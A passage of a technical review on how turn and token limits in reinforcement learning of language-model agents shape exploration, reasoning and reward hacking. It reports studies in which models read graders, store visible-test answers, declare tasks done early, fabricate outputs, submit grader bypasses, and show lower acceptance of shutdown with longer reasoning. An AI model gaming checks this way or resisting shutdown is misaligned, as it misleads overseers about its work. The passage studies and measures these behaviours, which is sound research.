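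Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested *AgentGym-RL*, a training framework, with Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. Their agents answered questions by querying a search engine. With a limit of 10 turns, reward rose faster at first than with a limit of 5, then collapsed. With a limit of 5, training was stable but reward stopped improving at a lower level. They attribute the collapse to noisy updates, the difficulty of assigning credit, and the model learning habits that had only coincided with success, though they did not test these causes separately.

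Ten turns was therefore too many in this search task, but it was the short, stable setting for Shen and colleagues, and even 50 turns helped on AppWorld. Whether a given number of turns is long or short depends on how many the task needs and how well the model already performs.

### Limits that change during training

Shen and colleagues and Xi and colleagues both respond by starting with a low limit and raising it. The agent first learns to finish easy tasks, where it is relatively easy to tell which actions led to success, and gets room to explore once it has some competence. Xi and colleagues add a fixed number of turns at set intervals. With this schedule, their 7B model scored 38.25 on the search tasks, compared with 34.00 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 18.75 before training.

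Shen and colleagues compared two schedules that raise the turn limit from 10 to 30. One adds a turn each training round, and the other multiplies the starting limit by the round number, so it reaches 30 by the third round. In the small WebArena experiment, the faster schedule scored 32.25% and the slower one 29.50%, a difference of less than two of the 62 test tasks. The results in the table, from 427 WebVoyager tasks and 812 WebArena tasks, are much stronger evidence that a rising limit beats a fixed one in this setting.

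Under the rising schedule, the agent's episodes first got shorter, then longer once the limit reached 30, when it also went back to earlier pages and started new searches more often. In one task, it had to find an apple pie recipe with good ratings and a stated baking temperature. Early in training, it kept returning to the first recipe it had found. After the limit rose, it tried another recipe, found no temperature, went back to the list and picked one that met every condition. If the run had ended in the early phase, it would have produced an agent that rarely backtracks, and its results would not have shown that the same model could learn to.

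To find out when to stop raising the turn limit, Zhang and colleagues trained separate 7B models at fixed limits from 10 to 80 turns. On AppWorld, the score for the best of eight attempts rose from about 17% at 10 turns to about 60% at 30, then stayed level up to 60. On BFCL it leveled off between 20 and 50. They also say that both benchmarks stop episodes at 50 steps, so limits above that may have changed little. Once scores level off, extra turns use more compute without improving results.

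Their controller sets a target for the turn limit by finding the length that 90% of the last 100 successful episodes do not exceed and adding 10 turns. At each training step, the limit moves a tenth of the way toward that target. For example, if 90% of successes finish within 18 turns, the target is 28, and a limit of 50 falls to 47.8 at the next step. The limit settled in the range where scores had leveled off whether it started at 10 or 50, and on AppWorld the controller cut the tokens used per training step by up to 25%.

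In the same experiments, schedules that only raise the limit gave mixed results. The multiplying schedule reached 55.8% on BFCL with the 7B model, below both fixed limits, and scored below the fixed limit of 50 on AppWorld with the 14B model. Starting with a low limit and raising it therefore does not reliably improve results in every environment, although it worked well for the teams that proposed it.

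A controller like this could also fail where a loophole exists, because it counts any rewarded episode as a success. Zhang and colleagues did not test this case. Suppose honest solutions take about 25 turns and a hack takes three. The 90% mark would stay near 25 until hacks made up more than nine tenths of the successes. It would then fall to three, and the target limit would fall to 13. Honest solutions would no longer fit, so the hack would be the only way to earn reward.

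### Recovering from errors

More turns also change what a trained agent is good at. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), Zhu, Jin and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. They trained with the full turn limit for each task, then tested both versions with only part of it. The prompt stated how many turns were left. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the 4B model solved in at least one of eight attempts, with GRPO as the training method.

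| Task and full limit | Base, quarter of turns | Trained, quarter of turns | Base, all turns | Trained, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, grid navigation (70) | 30.3 | 28.7 | 61.6 | 72.4 |
| DeepCoder-MT, programming (10) | 34.0 | 29.2 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
| BFCL, function calls (24) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 |
| InterCode-SQL, database queries (10) | 23.1 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |

The trained model beat the untrained one on every task when it had all its turns, but with a quarter of them it had no advantage on any task and was worse at programming. The reversal in programming was larger for the 8B model. Training raised its score by almost ten points with all ten turns but lowered it from 42.8% to 31.5% with a quarter of them. The pattern depends partly on the algorithm, since the 4B model trained with PPO still beat the untrained model on FrozenLake with a quarter of its turns.

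The programming problems in DeepCoder-MT could still be solved under the tight limit. The agent submits a complete program on each turn, sees the unit test results and revises it, so a good enough first draft could solve any problem in one turn. Training seems to have made first drafts slightly worse. Over a training run, the reward for whole episodes rose by 0.331, while the average score of individual submissions fell by 0.097.

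Zhu and colleagues then put both versions of the 4B model in identical situations and compared their next actions. The trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of programming situations and 42.8% of grid situations, but in 67.3% and 65.7% when the researchers introduced an error just before. It also solved 38.5% of the programming episodes with an introduced error, compared with 22.9% for the base model. It had learned to recover from mistakes more than to avoid them, which makes sense when ten submissions are available and only the final result counts.

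Their analysis of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, suggests how training can produce long sequences of actions that were very rare before it. The base model assigned the trained model's individual actions only slightly lower probabilities than its own. Over whole successful episodes, the two models' probabilities differed far more, with the logarithm of their ratio reaching about 228 for the trained model's episodes, compared with 26 for the base model's. Training had made a chain of fairly ordinary actions much more likely as a whole. This process doesn't depend on whether the actions solve the task honestly, so a long hack made of ordinary-looking steps could become common in the same way if it appeared often enough to be rewarded.

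The proposed remedy is to vary the limit during training. For each group of rollouts, the software picks a limit between 10% and 100% of the full one and states it in the prompt. Across tasks and algorithms, this raised scores by an average of 7.5 points at a quarter of the turns and did not lower them at the full limit. In the programming task, the 4B model trained with GRPO scored 38.1% at a quarter of the turns and 61.2% at the full limit, both better than the base model.

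These results give researchers studying reward hacking a reason to test models at more than one episode length. Resubmitting a program in response to test results is a legitimate skill, but an agent would use the same loop to probe a hidden test with odd answers. A training run that allows only one submission gives the model no practice at resubmitting. A model that has had this practice may also look no more capable than its base model in short test episodes.

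### Summaries in place of the full history

The software can also have a model summarize old observations instead of dropping them. *From Player to Master* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains the model that writes the summaries. A fixed copy of Qwen2.5-14B plays repeated games of rock-paper-scissors or poker against an opponent with an exploitable strategy. Only a summary of at most 512 tokens carries over from one game to the next. A second copy of the model writes it from the latest game and the previous summary, and GRPO trains only this second copy. The table gives average scores over five games.

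| What the player gets from earlier games | Rock-paper-scissors | Poker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 | −1.36 |
| Full record | 0.02 | −1.22 |
| Summary by the untrained model | 0.21 | −0.23 |
| Summary by the trained model | 3.28 | 2.03 |

Keeping the full record barely helped in poker and hurt in rock-paper-scissors, so losing old text isn't always a disadvantage. In a separate test on database and data-science tasks, the full record helped slightly and the trained summary helped more. Writing a good summary evidently requires training, at least for a model of this size.

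Cai and colleagues trained one summarizer on two-turn episodes and another on five-turn episodes, where a turn is a whole game followed by an update to the summary. Over ten test games, the summarizer trained on longer episodes did better, and its lead grew after the first few games. They attribute the advantage to practice in keeping a hypothesis about the opponent and revising it when new evidence contradicts it.

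The standard reward for each summary was the result of the next game alone. When the researchers instead used the total from all later games, the poker score fell from 2.03 to 0.61 and training often collapsed, which they attribute to luck in the later games. If the comparison of episode lengths used the standard reward, the benefit of five turns came from experience with later situations rather than from passing reward back over a longer span. This is close to MONA's separation of acting from credit, but without an overseer's approval.

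A researcher can therefore lengthen episodes without extending how far back rewards are credited, and should report the two lengths separately. In an environment with a loophole, an agent trained to write summaries might also learn to keep information that helps it exploit the loophole, such as the location of the grading program, because that would raise the next reward. Cai and colleagues did not study this.

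### More turns and short hacks

Allowing more turns does not by itself produce long hacks. The agent in *GUI Exploration Lab*, built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, could take about 12 turns to reach a target screen. On each turn, it could either click on the screen or declare the task complete. In one run, it learned to declare completion too early, and its average output length fell sharply while its reward rose fast. The 12-turn limit did not favor a 12-turn hack, because a single action earned reward sooner and was far easier to find.

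*GUI Exploration Lab* attributes the hack to a reward that depended mainly on the final turn's output, and to the rule that an episode normally ends with a declaration of completion. Elsewhere, the paper describes the reward as 1 for reaching the target screen and 0 otherwise. An early declaration should earn nothing under that reward, so the hacked run presumably gave some credit for the declaration itself. The fix was to keep mostly click actions, after which output length stayed stable and reward rose gradually. These multi-turn runs took about 36 GPU hours, so a small group could run a similar experiment.

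Shorter episodes alone don't prove that an agent is hacking its reward. The web agent that Shen and colleagues trained with a 10-turn limit also used fewer turns over time, but its success rate on separate tests rose. As with a falling truncation rate, someone has to look at what the agent did to find out why its episodes got shorter.

Apart from that one run, these experiments measured task success and did not count hacks, and a weak checker can count hacks as successes. In Shen and colleagues' larger runs, the training reward came from a 27-billion-parameter model that judged whether an episode had succeeded. Its judgments matched WebArena's own checks 88.9% of the time. In one test, their agent had to find a code repository from 2022, noted that the one it had found was from 2021, and submitted it anyway. They attribute this to poor self-checking, which is plausible, but an agent could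 also learn this habit from a judge that sometimes accepts wrong answers. The final WebArena scores came from the benchmark's own checks, so fooling the judge can't fully explain the overall improvement there.

Agents trained with enough turns learned to explore, use feedback and recover from errors. A multi-step hack uses all of these skills, so the experiments suggest that short runs leave out practice in them as well as the hack itself. A higher turn limit does not necessarily increase hacking, because extra turns also let agents finish honest solutions, which compete with short hacks for reward.

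A hacking experiment may also need more turns than the number at which task success levels off. On AppWorld, 30 turns were enough for nearly all the gain in success that Zhang and colleagues found. An agent that first had to find the checker, read it and test a way around it might need 50, and a limit chosen to save money on the intended task would end the rollout before the agent finished.

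## Limits on reasoning length and what they do to deliberation

An agent can spread its work over many turns, but a model in single-turn training has to do all its written work in one response. The token limit therefore restricts how much it can work out before it answers, including how far it can plan or reconsider a hack.

A model calculates each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. The last layer's result can return to the first layer only as a written token. A model that answers immediately has to fit every dependent step into one pass. If it writes down an intermediate result, the next pass can start from that result, so more tokens allow a longer chain of dependent steps.

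Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, estimate that a model needs about 100 tokens for each deduction in a logic-grid puzzle. Filling a 5×5 grid takes 25 deductions, or 2,500 tokens, and filling an 8×8 grid takes 6,400 tokens, even if the model never backtracks. Wong's limit of 1,536 tokens allows about 15 deductions, and TRL's default of 256 allows two. These numbers are rough, because a model can do easy steps without writing them down and can learn to write more tersely.

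### Switching reasoning off, capping it and penalizing it

Researchers restrict reasoning in three main ways. One is to switch it off, as Wong did. Gema and colleagues disabled the thinking mode of Claude models and started the responses of open models such as DeepSeek-R1 with an empty reasoning section. This usually leaves a little reasoning, because the model can still write some steps in its answer.

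Developers can also cap reasoning length, usually by truncating the response. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, instead interrupt the model at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens. The software inserts a message that time is up, and the model gets about 2,000 more tokens to answer. This still limits the number of reasoning steps, but the checker has an answer to grade, and a model that was nearly finished may get it right.

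The third way is to penalize length. A long solution then earns less reward than a short one but can still earn some, so training can reinforce it when nothing shorter works.

All three can apply during training or only at test time. A cap at test time shortens only the answer being generated, but a cap during training changes how the model reasons even when it is later given a higher limit.

### What a cap costs

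In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) lowered the token limit to make a model more concise. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, whose usual limit is 32,768 tokens, on mathematics with much lower limits, and scored truncated responses as wrong. They also tested a method called LASER, which allows 16,384 tokens and adds 0.5 to the reward for correct answers within a target length. The table gives accuracy in percent. The averages cover four mathematics benchmarks, of which AIME 2024 is the hardest and MATH500 the easiest.

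| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 83.9 | 56.9 | 10,177 |
| Limit of 8,192 | 24.8 | 81.8 | 55.3 | 2,915 |
| Limit of 6,144 | 20.2 | 80.9 | 52.3 | 2,009 |
| Limit of 4,096 | 19.2 | 77.7 | 49.4 | 1,646 |
| LASER, target of 2,048 | 29.2 | 83.6 | 57.1 | 2,895 |

With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the model used 71% fewer tokens and lost only 1.6 points of accuracy on average, but a seventh of its accuracy on AIME. More than 45% of training responses hit the limit at first, and more than 10% still did after 200 steps. The limit affects hard problems far more, since over 75% of responses to AIME problems exceed it, compared with 15% for MATH500.

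The trained model's average response on AIME also shrank from 15,956 tokens to 4,465, about half the limit. Training evidently shortened its responses in general, as well as removing the longest ones.

LASER with a target of 2,048 tokens produced almost the same average length as the cap of 8,192, but without any loss on AIME, so brevity alone can't explain the loss under the cap. A cap scores a correct long answer as a failure, while LASER still gives it a reward of 1, so the model can keep long reasoning for problems that need it. The loss under the cap also seems smaller for stronger models. The same cap lowered the AIME accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters by only 1.2 points.

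Liu, Zhou and colleagues found that a model exploited a length penalty that rewarded responses for being shorter than others in their group. It gave overly brief answers, especially to simple questions, and training accuracy at first fell while total reward rose.

As training with a variant of LASER shortened a model's reasoning, GPT-4.1-mini classified the reasoning behaviors that remained. The share of backtracking, in which a model abandons an approach and tries another, fell from over 30% to just above 10%, while the shares of verification, enumeration and subgoal setting stayed roughly the same. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" also became rarer per token under all the methods tracked, including the 8,192-token cap. In mathematics, much of this backtracking was redundant. But a model would presumably also use backtracking to reconsider a plan to cheat, and nobody seems to have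 tested whether shortening its reasoning makes it less likely to do so.

### Starting short and raising the limit

In a 2025 post, Luo, Tan and colleagues describe training DeepScaleR on a modest budget by raising the length limit during training. They started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and used 3,800 A100 GPU hours, at a cost of about $4,500. They estimate that following DeepSeek-R1's recipe, with a limit of at least 32,000 tokens from the start, would have taken at least 70,000 hours.

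Agentica's model card, *DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview*, gives the settings for each stage. The scores for the second and third stages come from the team's later model card, *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, because the first card gives two different scores for the end of the second stage.

| Limit | Training steps | GPUs | Rollouts per prompt | AIME 2024 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 | 0–1,040 | 8 | 8 | 33% |
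| About 16,000 | 1,040–1,520 | 32 | 16 | 38% |
| About 24,000 | from 1,520 | 32 | 16 | 43% |

According to the card, AIME accuracy rose from 22.9% to 33% in the first stage, but its results table lists the untrained model at 28.8%. The lower starting score probably comes from testing under the 8,000-token limit, which many of the untrained model's answers would exceed. If so, more than half of the first stage's apparent gain only returned the model to the accuracy it already had under a longer limit.

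The later gains don't isolate the effect of the limit either, because the number of rollouts per prompt doubled at the same time as the limit, and training continued throughout. Still, the card reports significant improvements within 200 steps of the final increase.

The accuracy lost to a cap of 8,000 tokens evidently varies, even for one model and one set of problems. DeepScaleR's model scored 33% on AIME after this first stage. Liu, Zhou and colleagues used the same starting model, the same training problems and nearly the same limit, but their model ended at 24.8%. The reward for wrong answers differed (−0.5 in their runs and 0 in DeepScaleR's), and the number of training steps may have differed too.

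Larger projects let responses grow much further. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a run in which average responses on AIME and a programming benchmark passed 20,000 tokens while AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 68% to 80%. But a high limit doesn't always produce long responses. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) notes that responses in one project, Light-R1, settled at about 9,000 tokens under a limit of 24,000.

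### Why a short limit looks better in a small run

Khatri and colleagues measured how the value of a longer limit depends on the amount of training. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics with limits of about 14,000 and 32,000 tokens and fitted a curve to the pass rate *R* on held-out problems after *C* GPU hours:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid / *C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the pass rate at the start, *A* is the ceiling the curve approaches, *C*_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and *B* controls how steep the curve is.

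| Limit | Ceiling *A* | *C*_mid, GPU hours | Steepness *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 14,000 | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| About 32,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |

The longer limit raises the ceiling by 3.5 points, more than the margin of error of about 2 points estimated from repeated runs. But the long run needs 4.4 times as much compute to make half its gain. On these curves, when the short run has made half its gain, the long run has made only about 6% of its own. If both start from a pass rate of 30%, the curves cross at about 35,000 GPU hours.

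One of Wong's basic runs used about 12 GPU hours. The models, tasks and GPUs differ too much for a direct comparison, but a small group that compares two limits will almost certainly stop long before any point where the longer limit overtakes the shorter one. It would conclude that the short limit works better, which would be correct for its own budget.

Khatri and colleagues also tried replacing the interruptions with a length penalty, which did not improve performance. They warn that training usually became unstable when 10% to 15% of responses were truncated. The low-limit runs by Skywork and by Liu, Zhou and colleagues started with truncation rates above that range but did not collapse. Their truncation rates fell as the model learned to write shorter responses, whereas the rate in the unstable runs tended to rise late in training. Khatri and colleagues excluded truncated responses, so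 a rising rate left fewer usable ones in each batch.

Even with a fixed limit, accuracy doesn't rise steadily with the length of the reasoning. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three small models with a limit of about 16,000 tokens and varied the strength of the length penalty, so that each setting produced a model with a different average length. In many cases, accuracy peaked at an intermediate length. The clearest example was a 4-billion-parameter model that scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with responses of about 6,600 tokens but only 19.5% with over 12,000. The pattern also appeared in programming. (For one model, training without a penalty did about as well as the best penalized setting or slightly better.)

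In an experiment that sampled many answers to each problem, the most frequent answer was correct on more problems as responses got longer, but a growing share of samples gave some other answer. Any single answer therefore became less reliable, although a majority vote would still be more accurate with longer responses.

This result is compatible with the higher ceiling that Khatri and colleagues found, because they changed the maximum length, while Nohara and colleagues kept the maximum fixed and changed the average length. The training budgets also differed greatly. Nohara and colleagues stopped each set of runs once the slowest had used at least 576 GPU hours, so the models that reasoned longest may have needed more training to become consistent.

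### Reasoning beyond the training limit

A low training limit would matter less if models could make good use of extra tokens after training, but most of the open models that Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested in *e3* could not. These models' accuracy on AIME 2025 hardly improved between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, a range near or beyond the limits they had trained under.

Setlur and colleagues use a simple probability model to explain when extra tokens help. Suppose each attempt at a problem fails with probability *p*, attempts are independent, and the language model always recognizes a correct answer. If it has room for *k* attempts, it fails only when all of them fail, which has probability *p*ᵏ. With *p* = 0.8, it succeeds 20% of the time with one attempt, 49% with three and 89% with ten. If it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, more attempts help little, and it can improve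 only by making better first guesses.

Their experiments support this. In the CountDown arithmetic game, where checking an equation is much easier than finding one, a model trained with a limit of 512 to 1,000 tokens kept improving at 8 to 16 times that length. In multiplication, which the model was bad at checking, it gained at most 2 points from 16 times the length. After the researchers taught it to check its multiplication, it benefited from the extra length. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) similarly concludes from other work that extra computation helps when it produces varied attempts that can be judged reliably.

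The token limit used in training determines whether the model learns to make several attempts. Setlur and colleagues trained models on easy mathematics problems with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The model trained at 4,000 did best when tested at 4,000, but it tended to stop early and gained nothing when the test limit rose from 8,000 to 32,000. Training at 16,000 was hard to optimize, and the resulting model did worse at 16,000 than the one trained at 8,000. Training at 8,000 gave the best results at longer test lengths.

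The length limit needed in training depended on problem difficulty. With training responses limited to 8,000 tokens, a model trained only on easy problems did better on AIME 2025, where it could use 32,000 tokens, than models also trained on harder problems. Many good solutions to the harder problems didn't fit within the training limit, so training on those problems taught the models to commit to an answer too soon.

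Setlur and colleagues trained on easy problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens, then on harder ones with a limit of 16,000. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 43.8% on AIME 2025, up from 35.5%, and continued to improve up to 32,000 tokens. For each stage, they suggest the smallest limit at which doubling the tokens allowed at test time multiplies accuracy by at most 1.2. If a model solves 30% of problems at 4,000 tokens, 40% at 8,000 and 44% at 16,000, the limit would be 8,000.

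Masking might also help a model use a longer token limit than it was trained with. *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview* credits masking for a model that trained at 32,000 tokens and worked at 64,000. But masking brought no such benefit in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, so the explanation is doubtful.

### Finding a hack

A limit on reasoning could reduce hacking because the model needs a long chain of steps to find a hack, or because it needs room to consider whether to use one it has already found. A researcher can test the second explanation separately by making the hack obvious.

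Many known hacks take little search to find. Wong's model found the test override with its reasoning mode off, and the early declarations in *GUI Exploration Lab* took a single action. Models find such hacks through random variation between rollouts, so they don't have to plan in writing.

A more elaborate hack may need written planning. If each step of the plan takes about as many tokens as a deduction in a logic puzzle, a plan with 30 dependent steps needs about 3,000 tokens, which exceeds a limit of 1,536 or 2,048. The *p*ᵏ model also implies that long reasoning helps a model search for a hack only if it can recognize one that would work. A model that can read the grading program can consider an exploit, see that the grader would catch it and try another, all in one response. If the grader is hidden, the model has little to check its ideas against, and a higher token limit may help it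 much less than a second submission would.

There is little direct evidence about this kind of search. The exploits in the most relevant tests are simple by design, so that weaker models can carry them out too.

### Deciding whether to use it

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight such settings, five of them outside programming. In the simplest, a multiple-choice question comes with a note identifying the wrong answer that will probably score highest. In another, a model with a command line has to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading program, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary of an article that did not exist.

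More reasoning could make a model hack less or more. If the model hacks on instinct but usually reasons in line with what its developers want, reasoning may give it a chance to reconsider. If it hacks on purpose, reasoning may help it notice the opportunity and act on it.

Six models from 2025 were tested at low and high reasoning effort, which for the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro meant budgets of 2,480 and 16,000 tokens. All six hacked more often at high effort, though the error bars overlapped for three of them. The effect was largest in OpenAI's models. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced hacking. In a sales task where the model could meet its quota only by logging invalid sales, the Claude models cheated less with more reasoning, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated more.

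The two Claude models hacked at least as often with no reasoning as they did at either budget. For these models, a little reasoning seems to have prevented some instinctive hacks, and a lot of it brought some hacking back. An experiment that switches reasoning off can therefore find more hacking than one with a short budget, even though the comparison between low and high effort suggests that less reasoning leads to less hacking.

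The same work found that reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of hacking by 32% to 170% in four pairs of open models. This effect is much larger than that of reasoning effort, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes hacking. Training changed the models' habits and abilities as well as the length of their reasoning, and some of the untrained models were too weak to hack the harder settings.

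Gema and colleagues found equally mixed results when they asked models about being shut down. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. For o3 the share rose from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek-R1 it stayed at about 71%. Trends on most of their other safety questions were flat or noisy. The questions were multiple-choice and hypothetical, so the answers are only weak evidence of what the models would do. On questions about accepting changes to their training, several models gave worse answers once reasoning was switched on, but longer reasoning made little further difference. As with the Claude models' hacking, whether reasoning is on at all seems to matter at least as much as its length.

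*Think Before You Lie* (2026), however, reports that reasoning made models less likely to deceive in realistic moral dilemmas, and that continuing to reason made them more honest still. Reasoning that led to deception was also shorter than reasoning that led to honesty. The models had already received the usual chatbot training, which teaches honesty, so their reasoning may have drawn on good habits from that training.

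*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) suggests how these results could fit together. It measured patterns in models' internal activity associated with reward hacking. In models that researchers had partly trained to misbehave, written reasoning strengthened these patterns compared with answering directly. Reasoning made less difference in models that already misbehaved consistently, and it did not create the patterns in well-behaved models. Reasoning may therefore amplify a tendency the model already has, which would explain why the effect differs so much between models. The patterns often appeared early in the reasoning, so a short reasoning budget would not necessarily prevent them.

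All of these experiments changed the length of reasoning in finished models. During training, a limit also affects which reasoning gets reinforced. A model might consider the test override, reject it, and write an honest program that fails. If another rollout in the group succeeds with the override, GRPO penalizes the whole first rollout, including the tokens that rejected the hack. Over many updates, the model could lose the habit of refusing. With reasoning switched off, the model seldom writes such a refusal, so training has little direct chance to penalize one. If someone later switches reasoning back on, the model may refuse hacks it used throughout training, or it may reason its way to them. Which of these happens can't be predicted from its hacking rate during training.

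## Reward hacking measured in long tasks

Several 2026 benchmarks gave finished models much longer tasks than a low-budget training run allows and counted how often the models hacked the reward. Some hacks were too long to fit in a short episode, and others began only after hundreds of steps of legitimate work.

### How often agents try

Desai and colleagues ran 13 combinations of model and agent software five times each on the 20 tasks in *SWE-Marathon*, or 1,300 attempts in total. A language model read the full log of each attempt, along with the submitted files and the grader's output, and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The score was based on what the agent's code and commands did, not what the agent claimed. A score of 0.3 marks the first action that looks like part of an exploit, such as probing the grader or opening a solution file. A score of 0.85 or more means the submitted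 work contained a deliberate way around the grader.

Agents took at least one such action in 179 attempts (13.8%) and submitted a bypass in 132 (10.2%). The rates differed enormously between models.

| Model | Attempts | At least one exploit-like action | Submitted a bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 200 | 28.5% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 200 | 27.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 16.0% | 12.0% |
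| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 200 | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 100 | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 200 | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 100 | 1.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro account for 96 of the 132 bypasses, so the overall rate depends heavily on the choice of models. The agent software also matters, since in a sample of failed attempts, reward hacking accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's failures with one agent program and 24% with another.

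None of the 132 bypasses earned any reward. Before release, Desai and colleagues had other agents search each task for loopholes, then patched 12 exploits found this way. They also built tampering checks into the graders. The lack of successful hacks is therefore a result of careful grading, and is little evidence of what the same agents would achieve against an ordinary test suite. An exploit that left no trace in the log would have looked like a legitimate success, so Desai and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds.

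### Long hacks that still save work

Several of the exploits took 30 to 40 steps or more, so they could not have happened in the 5-turn and 10-turn episodes that some agent training uses. But attempted exploits used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest attempts at the same task.

Raising a rollout limit can make room for a long exploit well before it makes room for an honest solution. The median attempt at *SWE-Marathon* took 2,347 steps. A limit of 50 turns, which counted as long in the AppWorld experiments, would allow a 40-step exploit but almost no honest solution to tasks of this size. The average attempt wrote about 150,000 tokens. If exploits had the same ratio of written to total tokens, they would write roughly 7,500 to 67,500. Aria Wong's limit of 1,536 tokens would exclude all of them, while *DAPO*'s limit of 20,480 would allow some but still cut off the average honest attempt.

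Short episodes also miss hacks that agents turn to late in a task. One agent building a C compiler gave up on the remaining language features at about step 513 and instead started producing the outputs that the visible tests expected. Another did substantial honest work on an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level program format, before deciding at step 1,505 to write a validity checker that relied on the test answers instead of WebAssembly's rules. The agents did not know their time limits, so an approaching deadline is unlikely to explain these changes. They seem to have switched after finding the honest work too hard, and a short episode would have ended before they found that out.

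Some agents gave up much sooner. One concluded after about 25 steps that it could not rebuild Kubernetes honestly, and spent the rest of the attempt on a bypass.

### Passing tests without a working program

A program can also pass every test the agent can see, without any tampering, and still fail in use. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how often this happens on 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which covers one feature. Hidden tests combine the same features. In a database task, for example, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping results separately, and a hidden test does both in one query. The reward hacking gap is

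Δ = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

Zhao and colleagues collected about 2,000 runs with several models and three kinds of search software. The software repeatedly prompted an agent to improve its program.

Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap grew with the size of the task, measured in lines of code in a reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. At the 90th percentile, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size (the abstract gives 28). At that slope, it would grow by about 50 points from the smallest task (1,500 lines) to the largest (110,000). But size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

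It is less clear how much of the gap is hacking and how much is incomplete work. Four programs show the range.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler that stores the answers to the visible tests | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Honest C compiler from earlier in the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| SQL database with separate code for each feature | 100% | 35% | 65 |
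| C compiler that Claude built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

The first program is a hack because it looks up stored outputs and compiles nothing. The search software selected it over a real compiler because its visible score was higher. GRPO would have favored the same program.

The database is harder to classify. Its features each work alone, but they do not share the information they need to work together. Zhao and colleagues count this as moderate reward hacking, though they write that it is not deliberate. They found that such failures were common and deliberate exploits were rare. The database earned its score without doing what the task required, but so would a program whose author made an honest attempt and lacked the skill to finish it.

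Some of their other results suggest that lack of skill explains much of the gap. When they added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, but it rose by 25 points on the C compiler and barely moved on several tasks. If agents had mainly been exploiting missing tests, adding those tests should have helped more consistently. Weaker models also had larger gaps. Deliberate bypasses in *SWE-Marathon* did not follow that pattern, since GPT-5.5 submitted the most and MiniMax M2.7, one of the cheapest models tested, submitted none.

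Nobody developed the supervised compiler against *SpecBench*'s visible tests, so it cannot have gamed them. Its gap came almost entirely from accepting invalid programs, which the test suite used to develop it had not covered. Zhao and colleagues conclude that reward hacking extends to human-guided work, but the result also shows that incomplete development tests can produce a gap of 14.5 points. A low gap can also mislead, because a program that passes no tests has a gap of zero.

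The gap shows that visible tests overstate the quality of large programs more than small ones, but it is weak evidence that agents choose to cheat more often on large tasks. The distinction matters less for studying training, because an optimizer rewarded on the visible tests would reinforce the broken database at least as strongly as the stored answers. A low-budget run would probably show little of how either problem grows with program size, because a response of 2,048 tokens holds perhaps 200 lines of code, far fewer than even the smallest *SpecBench* task requires.

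### Longer chains of steps

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) varied task length more directly. It has four kinds of work, such as analyzing logs and building a machine learning pipeline, each divided into six steps. Chains contain up to seven steps, and later steps need the files that earlier ones produced. Attempts are limited to 15 minutes, so even the longest chains are short compared with the tasks in *SWE-Marathon*.

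The software logged every command and file access, and fixed rules flagged hacks such as reading the grader's private files, editing a benchmark or inventing the output of a skipped step. A flagged run counted as a hack even if its answer was correct. Thaman checked 100 runs by hand and found that the rules had wrongly flagged 3 of 50 and missed no hacks in the other 50.

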